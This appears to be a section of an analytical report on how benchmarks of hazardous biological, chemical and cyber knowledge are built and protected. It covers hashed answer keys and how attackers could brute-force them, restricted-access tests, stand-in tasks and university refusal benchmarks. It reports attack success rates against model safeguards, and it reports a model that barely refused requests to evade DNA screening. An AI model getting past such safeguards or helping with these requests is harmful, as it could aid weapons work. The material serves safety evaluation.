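In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing a benchmark with an answer key that people can check answers against but not read. The idea comes from password storage. A well-run website runs each password through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, and stores only the string. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. When a user logs in, the website hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored string.

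Suppose the family that makes plum sauce wants to know whether chatbots have learned which wood it uses for its barrels. It publishes the question with a hash of the answer. Anyone can then ask a chatbot the question, hash its reply and compare the two hashes. If they match, the chatbot was right, and if not, the tester learns only that the family doesn't use that wood.

Bricman also combines each answer with its question before hashing, which cryptographers call salting. Otherwise, a thief could hash 10,000 likely answers once and check every question on the test against the results. Salting gives "chestnut" a different hash under every question, so the thief has to hash the whole list again for each one.

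The full procedure also checks that experts agree on the answers:

1. Each expert writes questions on her own speciality, hashes the answers with the questions as salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an organiser.
2. The organiser sends every expert the questions that the others wrote, without the hashes. Each expert answers the ones she can, leaves the rest blank, and returns her answers in hashed form.
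3. The organiser drops any question that too few experts answered, and then any question on which the hashes differ.
4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

The organiser can therefore confirm that the experts agree without reading a single answer. Esvelt wanted similar secrecy for his database of hazardous DNA.

But two answers count as agreeing only if they are spelled identically. If one cook writes "chestnut" and another writes "sweet chestnut", the hashes won't match and the organiser will throw out a good question. Bricman therefore recommends questions with narrow, unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. This works for testing recall but not for asking why an experiment failed, because two experts who agree on the cause will describe it in different words. The question writer could list possible causes to choose from, but then the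 answer would be easy to guess.

### How long the answers stay secret

Nobody can reverse a good hash, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Bricman defends against this by making each hash slow to compute. With his suggested settings, one core of an ordinary computer takes about a minute per hash, so an attacker with $c$ cores could find the answer among $N$ possibilities within about $N/c$ minutes.

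| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Longest search on one core |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Every true statement in a list of ten | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| One name from a list of 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 days |

Hashing is therefore almost useless for multiple-choice tests. WMDP was released with a readable answer key three months after Bricman's paper. Hashing the key would have made little difference, because one processor core could recover all 4,157 answers in under 12 days at four minutes a question.

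A thief can shorten even the seven-day search by dividing the work among rented cores. With 1,000 cores, searching all 10,000 names takes ten minutes and costs about $8, at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The test's makers could choose a slower hash, but honest testers would have to wait longer too. The scheme depends on a thief needing up to 10,000 hashes per question while a tester needs only one. Salting helps most when the test is long, because each question requires a separate search. Searching for the answers to 1,000 questions would take one core 19 years, or 1,000 cores a week.

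An attacker can weaken the scheme by using a language model to rank guesses and trying the most likely ones first. If a model's first answer is right on 30% of the questions, but its 50 best guesses include the right answer on 80%, its developer would report a score of 30%. An attacker with the same model and a single processor core could recover 80% of the answer key, spending at most 50 minutes on each question.

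Bricman admits that slow hashing and salting are the only defences his scheme has against this. He replies that a model able to get so close already has some of the knowledge, unlike a program that tries every sequence of characters. That seems right about the model, but he underrates how much it helps the thief to confirm a guess. The apprentice learning the ten-step teapot trick needed only about 20 tries once she could check each step. With a hashed key to the steps, she could check each guess in a minute and have the whole routine in about 20 minutes. The protection also weakens as models improve, which is when people most want to run the test.

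Reporting only the total score wouldn't solve the problem. As Bricman points out, a thief could change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total moved.

The questions also remain readable, so they can draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests hiding the important questions among less sensitive ones. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or score 10% by getting only those right. He considers both extremes very unlikely, though smaller distortions would be harder to rule out.

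### Who runs the virology and pathogen tests

Restricted access means sharing a benchmark only with vetted users, or running it for them without handing it over. SecureBio does this with several tests. Its Virology Capabilities Test contains laboratory problems, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's review of developers' biological tests (Ho and Berg, 2025). SecureBio has not released a companion benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, to the public.

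According to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies, has a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is part of another with the European Union's AI Office. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests in documents about their models.

SecureBio seems to have relaxed its policy towards developers. In an undated Q&A for scientists considering writing questions for a laboratory test, SecureBio said that the test would not be open access and that the data would be kept separate from companies that build models. It wanted governments and independent watchdogs to use the test, and promised the results to any organisation with a record of handling such data responsibly. Licensing an evaluation to a developer is hard to reconcile with that separation, unless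 the licence lets the company see its scores but not the questions.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how restricted access works in practice. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on October 26, 22 days before its public release. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without any biological safeguards, and suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. With the biological filters off, the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than its predecessor and far above the experts. It did modestly better than its predecessor on the Human Pathogen test and worse on two other private benchmarks.

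The model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the virology test that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, so the kind of guessing that affects WMDP probably did not inflate the original score much. Both scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer. This avoids treating refusals as a lack of knowledge, but if a model refused mainly the most dangerous questions, its score would mostly reflect its performance on the milder ones.

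The most useful finding came from a different private test, which covered ways to evade the screening of DNA orders. An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A public benchmark could have revealed the same weakness, but its makers would have had to publish the requests.

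### What outsiders have to take on trust

SecureBio publishes its methods, results and the limitations of its tests, but outsiders can't check the questions and answers for errors, as Gema and colleagues did for MMLU. SecureBio also has to keep on good terms with the developers it evaluates, since they give it early access to models and pay for licences. That doesn't show that its results are biased, but critics can't rerun the tests to check.

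When developers write and run the tests themselves, even less information reaches the public. Ho and Berg trust independent evaluators more, because a company may have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what it finds. They also doubt that fear of information hazards explains all the secrecy. Anthropic, for instance, set one warning threshold at five times the performance of people who had only the internet, which it gave as 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic didn't say whether scores could go above 100%, even though saying so would not help anyone make a weapon.

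Some material is harder to describe safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company developed three detailed attack scenarios to help test how robust its biological safeguards are, and showed them to selected outside parties but did not publish them. For the next model, OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science try to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards, in a secure setting. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the only conclusion OpenAI released, that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel threats. This test is probably as close to the real hazard as any can get, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

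Test items may be kept private for reasons other than dangerous content. The security company Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark items private to stop developers from training on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company's biological and chemical tests measure how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards, so they need no answer key. On the biological test, 2.9% of single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and 6.2% got past Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan lets anyone reuse these figures, but readers have to trust its claim that the attacks were equally hard for both models.

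### BioTIER's labels

A test's makers can give different people different levels of access. The labels in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, could support finer access rules. Marshall and colleagues labeled each of its 542 requests by risk set, theme, type of organism or toxin, and the apparent skill of the person asking. A separate tag marks requests about agents on official control lists.

These labels are meant to determine who gets a model's answers. A developer could use them to check that its public chatbot refuses the middle set of requests while a version for verified scientists answers them. The most dangerous set would stay closed to ordinary scientists too. Marshall and colleagues would consider giving biosecurity specialists access after further vetting, so that the specialists could measure what a model can still do once its developer has added safeguards.

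The makers of a capability benchmark could use similar labels to decide who gets the questions. They might publish the least hazardous questions, share the middle group with vetted universities, and test models on the most hazardous ones themselves. WMDP has a simple version of this, with one public and one private set. A middle level would have let a few outside groups repeat the comparison with the 122 withheld biology questions, which only Li and colleagues can do now.

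Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER to AI developers for testing models before release, and give everyone else only a public tracker of how models score. BioTIER tests whether models refuse requests, so it has no answers to protect, but a list of requests that experts consider catastrophic still shows which areas they think are dangerous.

### The same work on a harmless organism

The plum sauce family could also ask a chatbot to develop a fermented pear sauce from scratch, and watch it choose ingredients, set the timing and fix a batch that goes wrong. A chatbot that managed this could probably work out the plum sauce too. The family could publish the whole session. Hong and colleagues tested people this way by having novices produce a harmless virus.

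OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind for models. As Turner quotes it, an outside group called Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design checks on its own results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without guidance once a run had started.

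The simulation covers much more of the work than a written question does. It also addresses a specific worry about laboratory automation, which 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists at an OpenAI workshop helped the company identify as one of five bottlenecks for an expert attacker. But a simulated sample behaves only as its programmers expect, so a plan that works in the simulation might fail in a real laboratory. The simulation also assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, which few attackers have.

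OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an experiment that avoids the problem with simulation. Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, set up a simple system in a real laboratory, and GPT-5 tried over several rounds to make a routine DNA-copying procedure more efficient. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) presented the results as a sign that AI could speed up research. The same results could equally be evidence about misuse, because the ability to improve a procedure by trial and error helps with both.

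The main uncertainty is whether success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one. Many laboratories use the common harmless organisms, so a model's training data probably includes thousands of accounts of working with them, and the model may do worse with a dangerous organism that few people have handled. The stand-in also leaves out the difficulties of obtaining the dangerous organism and avoiding infection. A harmless request is also unlikely to trigger a model's safeguards, so the result may overstate how much help a member of the public could get with the dangerous version. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result on the simulated test.

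A group with restricted access could test this by giving a dozen models both a sensitive task and its harmless stand-in, and publishing only the correlation between the scores. If the correlation were high, outsiders could rely on the stand-in without seeing the sensitive task.

If a strong correlation means that the skills transfer well, a published solution to the harmless task would also help an attacker. SecureBio raised a similar concern after its test on DNA screening, in which GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and carried on helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but warned that the help might still work with harmful inputs. The makers of a stand-in task could reduce the risk of helping attackers by publishing the task and the scores but keeping the best solutions private.

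### Comparison with public proxy questions

Public proxy questions are the easiest of the four designs for outsiders to use, but each of the others is better in some respect.

| Design | Hazard if published | What outsiders can repeat | Academic credit | Closeness to the real hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy questions | Moderate, because the answers are readable but concern safer topics | All but the withheld questions | Good, mostly through unlearning research | One step away |
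| Hashed answers | Depends on how easily a thief can guess the answers | The scoring, but not a check of the answers | Possible, since anyone can compete | Direct, but only for facts with short, standard names |
| Restricted access | Low, unless the questions leak | Nothing without permission | A paper and citations, but few competitors | Can be direct |
| Harmless stand-ins | Low for the task, higher for a detailed solution | Everything the makers release, if outsiders can afford it | Potentially the best | The same skills, applied to a different target |

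A test's makers can still earn some recognition if they restrict access to it. SecureBio published a paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Pannu (2025) cited the test in written evidence to a committee of the US House of Representatives. But SecureBio can fund itself through grants, contracts and licences, while a young university researcher needs other academics to build on her benchmark. A conference such as NeurIPS also normally expects her to release the data.

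A harmless stand-in earns credit more easily because a high score is good publicity. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that the company presents as a way to make its models more useful to scientists. A university group could publish something similar and attract developers that want to advertise their models' skill in biology. But those developers would then compete to raise their scores, which would improve the abilities the test was supposed to monitor.

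The designs also exclude different people. Anyone can run a test with hashed answers, but specialists who might find mistakes in the key can't read it. If a virologist's answer doesn't match, she can't tell whether she or the key is wrong. Restricted access puts new groups at a disadvantage, because a university team that has never handled sensitive data has no record to show. Foreign colleagues may have to wait for an export-control check. Small developers and independent critics may also struggle to get access, though they are the most likely to ask questions that the large companies haven't.

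The main barrier to using stand-in tasks is cost. Almost anyone can download a set of questions, but repeating weeks of laboratory work requires staff, equipment and materials, and a realistic simulation is expensive to build. A well-funded biology department could do this work more easily than a computer science group, if someone there wanted to test a language model.

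## What university groups built in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

If cost, danger and weak credit kept academics from building capability benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, university groups should have been more willing to build tests that had fewer of these problems. Their published work in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity can be used to check this. The most useful case is the one published before WMDP.

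### SciMT

*Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced SciMT-Safety in December 2023, three months before WMDP. The team believed it was the first benchmark for the safety of AI systems in science. Nine of the team's 13 members worked at the University of Science and Technology of China, three at Microsoft Research and one at Nanyang Technological University. None listed an affiliation with an AI safety or biosecurity organisation.

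Besides the benchmark, the paper lists nine risks of using AI in science, shows how people could misuse existing chemistry programs, and describes a safeguard the team built, called SciGuard. SciGuard is a language model that stands between a user and scientific tools, and checks hazard databases and regulations before helping or refusing.

SciMT-Safety contains 432 harmful requests in chemistry and biology. A language model drafted them from a few handwritten examples, and people then refined them. In 177 of them, no substance is named and the request is worded as if by someone with little expertise. The other 255 come from 85 templates, each in three versions that identify the substance differently. If the substance were ethanol, the versions would use "alcohol", the systematic name "ethanol", and "CCO", a code for its molecular structure. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the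 familiar name may not recognise the code. SciMT-Safety also includes 115 benign requests, to detect systems that refuse everything.

GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmlessness. The team gave it background on each substance from Wikipedia or PubChem, a free chemical database, instead of an answer key. The grader needed information on a substance's dangers, but not on how to make it. SciGuard averaged 4.86, and GPT-4 on its own averaged 4.21. SciGuard runs on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was partly grading its own output. However, three people who scored a sample of 60 replies from other systems mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores.

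He and colleagues also measured a hazardous ability directly. They used a toxicity-prediction program to rank a list of chemicals, then compared the ranking with the official hazard labels on containers. At best, the top of the ranking held 22 times as many chemicals with a given label as a random selection would. The labels served as a free public answer key, but the test was of a specialised program rather than a chatbot, and the team presented it as a demonstration for readers rather than a benchmark for others to run.

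The team also tried to limit information hazards by blacking out sensitive details in the published paper and urging researchers to be cautious about releasing advanced models. They promised to put the benchmark online, but another team's later comparison of safety benchmarks lists its data as inaccessible.

SciMT shows that a mostly academic group could think of testing for this danger without WMDP as a model. But it doesn't refute the claim that academia would never have built a capability benchmark of hazardous knowledge, because the part meant for others to use has no hazardous answer key.

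### Official hazard lists as a source of questions

Later teams generated thousands of questions about dangerous substances by using a program to insert names from an official list into question templates. The list's labels supplied the answers, so experts didn't have to answer each question. A gardening society could do the same with a list of 100 plants labelled "shade" or "sun" and 20 templates, such as "Will [plant] scorch in full sun?", which would produce 2,000 questions.

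*ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combined about 1,700 chemicals with more than 500 templates to produce more than 30,000 test items. The team came from Yale, four Chinese universities and Meta. They took most of the chemicals from official lists, including Japanese and European regulations, American drug and transport rules, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and added safe ones from school textbooks. Students in related subjects helped write the templates, and GPT-4 produced others. At WMDP's average of $48 a question, 30,000 items would have cost over $1.4 million.

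Two of the benchmark's three tasks consist of yes-or-no questions about a chemical's properties and safe use. These tasks have an answer key, so in a narrow sense they form a capability benchmark. But the answers are mostly information found on warning labels, which helps people avoid accidents. The third task consists of questions about how to make a substance. GPT-4o looks up the hazards of every chemical mentioned in a reply, then rates the reply for quality and safety.

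Models did little better than guessing on the yes-or-no questions, but one weak model, Vicuna, scored surprisingly high. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how it guessed. They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model gets right). If the correct answer is "yes" 60% of the time, a model with no knowledge of chemistry that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1.00, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

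The data are on GitHub. The paper carries a content warning but describes no restriction on who may download them. In this respect, the project fits the earlier objection about inattentive academics.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), from four American universities, released *SoSBENCH* more cautiously, limiting the full set to verified researchers. The benchmark has 3,000 requests, 500 in each of six subjects, from chemistry to psychology. The team began with terms that official bodies classify as hazardous, such as chemicals with the highest danger ratings in a fire-safety standard, and looked up technical synonyms for them. They inserted the terms into templates and had a language model rewrite the results. Three small models then answered each request, and the team discarded requests that never drew a harmful reply.

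GPT-5 judged whether each reply violated a safety policy. The violation rate was 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 20.4% for GPT-5 itself and 10.6% for the best model tested, a version of Claude. These rates are fairly good for comparing the models of 2025, but they exaggerate how often a model would comply with an ordinary harmful request, because the team kept only requests that at least one small model had already complied with.

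The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute rather than a university, produced a larger benchmark of a similar kind, *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026). The researchers took the names of 1,548 controlled substances from international regulations and had language models combine each with a stage of misuse and a technical obstacle. For subjects such as law and economics, which have no controlled substances, they started from documented incidents.

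| Benchmark | Makers | Requests | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciMT-Safety (2023) | One Chinese university, with Microsoft Research and Nanyang | 432 harmful, 115 benign | A model rates harmlessness |
| ChemSafetyBench (2024) | Five universities and Meta | Over 30,000 | Hazard labels for two tasks, a model for the third |
| SoSBench (2025) | Four American universities | 3,000 harmful | A model labels policy violations |
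| SciHazard (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2,400 harmful, 600 benign | Models rate severity, refusal and usefulness |

The size of such a benchmark is a poor measure of the work that went into it. The comparison table in *SciHazard* lists one set of 240 questions and another of 1.75 million, a size possible only with templates and databases.

### What these tests leave unmeasured

Most of these benchmarks are refusal tests or something similar. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why such a test can't replace a capability benchmark. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an unlearning method that had lowered the model's score on WMDP biology almost to chance. On SoSBench's biology requests, the rate of policy violations fell only from 93% to 87%. For Mixtral, a larger model, it fell further, from 79% to 57%.

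One explanation is that the judge counted any attempt to comply as a violation, even a partly wrong one, so confident nonsense from a model that had lost its knowledge of biology would still count. Another is that Zephyr-7B kept some knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. SoSBench's results don't show which is right, because nobody checked whether the replies would have worked. This matters to developers because they would need to handle useless replies differently from useful ones.

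*SciHazard* tries to close this gap by scoring how much a reply would help. The score is

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the request from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it did not. $E$ rates how usable the reply is, and $N$ how much it adds to what the public can easily find, each from 1 to 4. If a request of severity 4 gets a fairly usable reply ($E = 3$) that anyone could have found online ($N = 1$), the score is $4 \times 1 \times 4/8 = 2$, out of a possible 5.

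To rate usability, a language model first searches for evidence and writes a ten-item checklist of what a working answer would contain, which is in effect a new answer key. Its accuracy depends on the model, so the team needed human experts to validate the scores. Three doctoral candidates graded replies to 173 requests, and each sample took an average of 1.47 hours before review. At that rate, grading one model's replies to all 2,400 harmful requests would take over 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

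The experts also agreed less when they gave a single rating for overall harm (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated usability (0.81) and added risk (0.77) separately. So refusal tests need fewer experts mainly because it is easier to judge whether a model refused than how dangerous its reply was. To measure the danger, Li, Xiong and colleagues again needed specialists, at least to check the automatic grader.

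A small group can measure how much detail a model discloses without checking whether the details are correct. Three people with affiliations at Chinese universities did this in *BioDisclose*, which has 480 prompts made by phrasing each of 24 expert-written scenarios in 20 ways. A program searches the replies for quantities, materials and ordered steps to distinguish detailed disclosure from general discussion.

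### Science benchmarks without a safety motive

Academics might also have produced measures of hazard unintentionally. People write tests of scientific ability because they want AI to help scientists, and developers are happy to advertise high scores. Han and colleagues describe one such test, ChemLLMBench, which adapts existing chemistry datasets into eight tasks. Its creators did not need to worry about weapons to write it, and it earned them a NeurIPS publication in 2023, before WMDP existed.

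Safety researchers later reused some general tests. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, made LAB-Bench, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues used in their study of uplift among novices. The WMDP team used MMLU to check for side effects of unlearning.

These tests would have revealed a good deal about hazard. WMDP biology scores correlate strongly with general ability, so a general science exam would have ranked most models in roughly the same order as WMDP did. A practical test might even have been better in one respect, because finding out why a harmless experiment failed takes judgement that an attacker would also need, whereas many of WMDP's questions test only factual knowledge.

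General tests are much less useful for checking safeguards, because removing one narrow area of knowledge changes a model's overall score only slightly. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, for example, changed little after unlearning. A developer would need questions about the dangerous knowledge itself to distinguish a model that had lost it from one that had kept it.

Someone also has to interpret the scores. A rise from 50% to 60% on a test of laboratory skill is good news to a biologist, and becomes a warning only when somebody asks whether the same skills could be used to cause harm. Ordinary incentives could therefore have produced many of the questions and a rough picture of how fast hazardous ability was growing, but someone concerned about safety would still have had to use them to assess the danger. This fits the claim that academia left to itself would have produced weaker benchmarks better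 than the claim that it would have produced none.

### Hacking competitions

In cybersecurity, universities did build benchmarks of a potentially dangerous skill, and they started early. Most use capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden string of characters called the flag.

A flag in a cybersecurity challenge is like a nonsense word written on a slip of paper inside a locked box. A player who reports the word must have opened the box, so the organiser can score everyone without watching. Knowing the word doesn't help anyone open the lock, so the answer key is harmless to read as well as easy to check. In biology, however, the correct answer to a question about a dangerous procedure is usually the dangerous knowledge itself.

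The tasks also come ready-made from competitions that universities, companies, governments and clubs hold every year. The organisers write the problems and make sure that people can solve them. A 2024 competition hosted by Carnegie Mellon University had 46 challenges and 6,957 participants, according to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025). An AI agent tested on it solved 19 challenges and placed in the top 23.6% of teams, a result that would help a university group promote its agent.

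In 2023, researchers at Princeton turned tasks from a high-school competition into a test of language models for the InterCode project. A group at New York University followed in 2024 with NYU CTF Bench, based on university-level contests. That August, Zhang, Perry and 25 colleagues, all at Stanford, released 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions in *Cybench* (2024). They did so partly because the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI had tested models on similar problems but had not made their tests public. The WMDP team had made a similar complaint about private tests of hazardous knowledge.

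*Cybench* also shows that competitions can provide a free measure of difficulty, because their organisers record how long the fastest human team took to solve each problem. The times ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best agents of 2024, working without hints, solved no problem that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Because most attempts at harder tasks scored zero, Zhang, Perry and colleagues divided each task into smaller questions, such as which file contained the flaw, so that an agent could earn partial credit. They published the answers to these questions and all their code, and included a working solution to every task to prove that it could be solved.

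At Delft University of Technology, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues built an open benchmark of ten hacking challenges, described in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026). Three of the team's six members were students. The best of the ten models they tested completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute also used public challenges for high-school and university students in an evaluation it published in February 2026.

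Publishing solutions seems to worry people less in cybersecurity, as Li and colleagues found when they screened WMDP's questions. One likely reason is that the solution to a practice problem only helps someone break into a practice machine. Some Cybench tasks use flaws found in real software, but companies can fix their software once a flaw is published, which isn't possible with a pathogen. Security researchers also need to know how attacks work to stop them, so a benchmark of attack skills has an obvious defensive use.

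Academics built capability benchmarks quickly in cybersecurity, where the barriers were low, which supports the idea that the barriers matter. It is harder to tell which barrier matters most, because all of them were low at once. Computer science departments already employ security specialists, the flags are harmless, the legal risk is smaller, and a high score brings credit.

University groups also built refusal tests, which have no hazardous answer key, and yes-or-no tests based on warning labels, whose key is harmless. No university group led a test of dangerous biology or chemistry with expert-checked answers. Academics were evidently willing to work on frightening subjects and could earn credit for it, so the hazardous answer key looks like a larger obstacle than a lack of interest. But a hazardous key also requires the most expensive experts, and there are too few benchmarks to tell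 how much of the obstacle is the danger and how much is the expense.

### Who made WMDP and who paid

WMDP (Li et al.) seems to have been led mainly from outside universities, although most of the institutions named on it are universities. The paper has more than 50 authors, and over half had a post at the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI or SecureBio. Eight of the nine people marked as first, second or third co-authors belonged to one of these organisations. The exception was Alexander Pan of Berkeley, one of the two lead authors.

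Each organisation brought something a computer science group would struggle to find alone. SecureBio knew the biological threats. Scale AI prepares data for AI developers. The Center for AI Safety already worked on the risks of advanced AI, and questions about the benchmark went to an address there. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, shared the senior role with Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

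The development money is harder to trace, because the acknowledgements list no grant that covered the cost. The only funding they list is the personal support described earlier, including Pan's fellowship in AI existential safety. So even Pan, the lead author without a post at any of the three organisations, had funding tied to AI risk.

Without the universities, the three organisations behind WMDP would have lost useful specialists but could probably have hired others. The university researchers depended more on the three organisations, which supplied most of the project's leaders and perhaps its budget. WMDP is therefore poor evidence that academics could build such a benchmark alone, but somewhat better evidence that they would join in once someone else had organised the work.

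SoSBench had quite different backers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge support from the National Science Foundation, the US Navy's and Air Force's research offices, DARPA, NASA and the Sloan Foundation, among others. These are ordinary funders of university research, and by 2025 their money could evidently support a test about dangerous science. But the grants may have covered the researchers' work in general, and SoSBench took far less expert time than WMDP, so the list doesn't show that the same funders would have paid dozens of specialists to write and check hazardous questions.

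### Influence from WMDP and the alarm of 2023

Later academic benchmarks are weak evidence of what universities would have done alone, since their makers could follow WMDP's example. *SoSBench*, *SciHazard* and *BioDisclose* all cite it. Jiang and colleagues also justified their own project by arguing that WMDP's multiple-choice questions are too harmless to show how a model responds to a dangerous request. Researchers can write a paper more easily when they can say what a well-known benchmark lacks than when they must first convince reviewers that the subject matters.

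A citation doesn't prove influence, because researchers are expected to cite earlier benchmarks, including ones they discovered after finishing their own. ChemSafetyBench is an exception in citing SciMT but not WMDP, which suggests a line of academic work on chemical safety that might have continued without WMDP. Han and colleagues could still have known about WMDP, and they were writing when AI misuse was already a common topic.

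SciMT appeared before WMDP and so couldn't have copied it, but the public alarm had already begun. It cites a July 2023 news report about a warning to the US Senate that chatbots could soon help criminals design bioweapons, and Anthropic's account of testing its models for biological risks. If companies' warnings helped prompt SciMT, it doesn't show academia acting without outside pressure. SciMT also cites a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how a program for discovering medicines could design toxic molecules instead. Drug discovery scientists had raised part of the concern before chatbots became famous, and a university chemist could have learned of it from a journal in her own field.

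The hacking benchmarks have a similar problem. Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite the 2023 US executive order on AI, which called for more work on benchmarks of cybersecurity risk. InterCode is a clearer case because it began as a general test of whether models could write and run code interactively, and hacking problems suited that test. It is good evidence that academics will measure a dangerous skill for ordinary reasons when someone else has already written the problems and the answers are safe to publish. Biology and chemistry had no comparable supply of problems.
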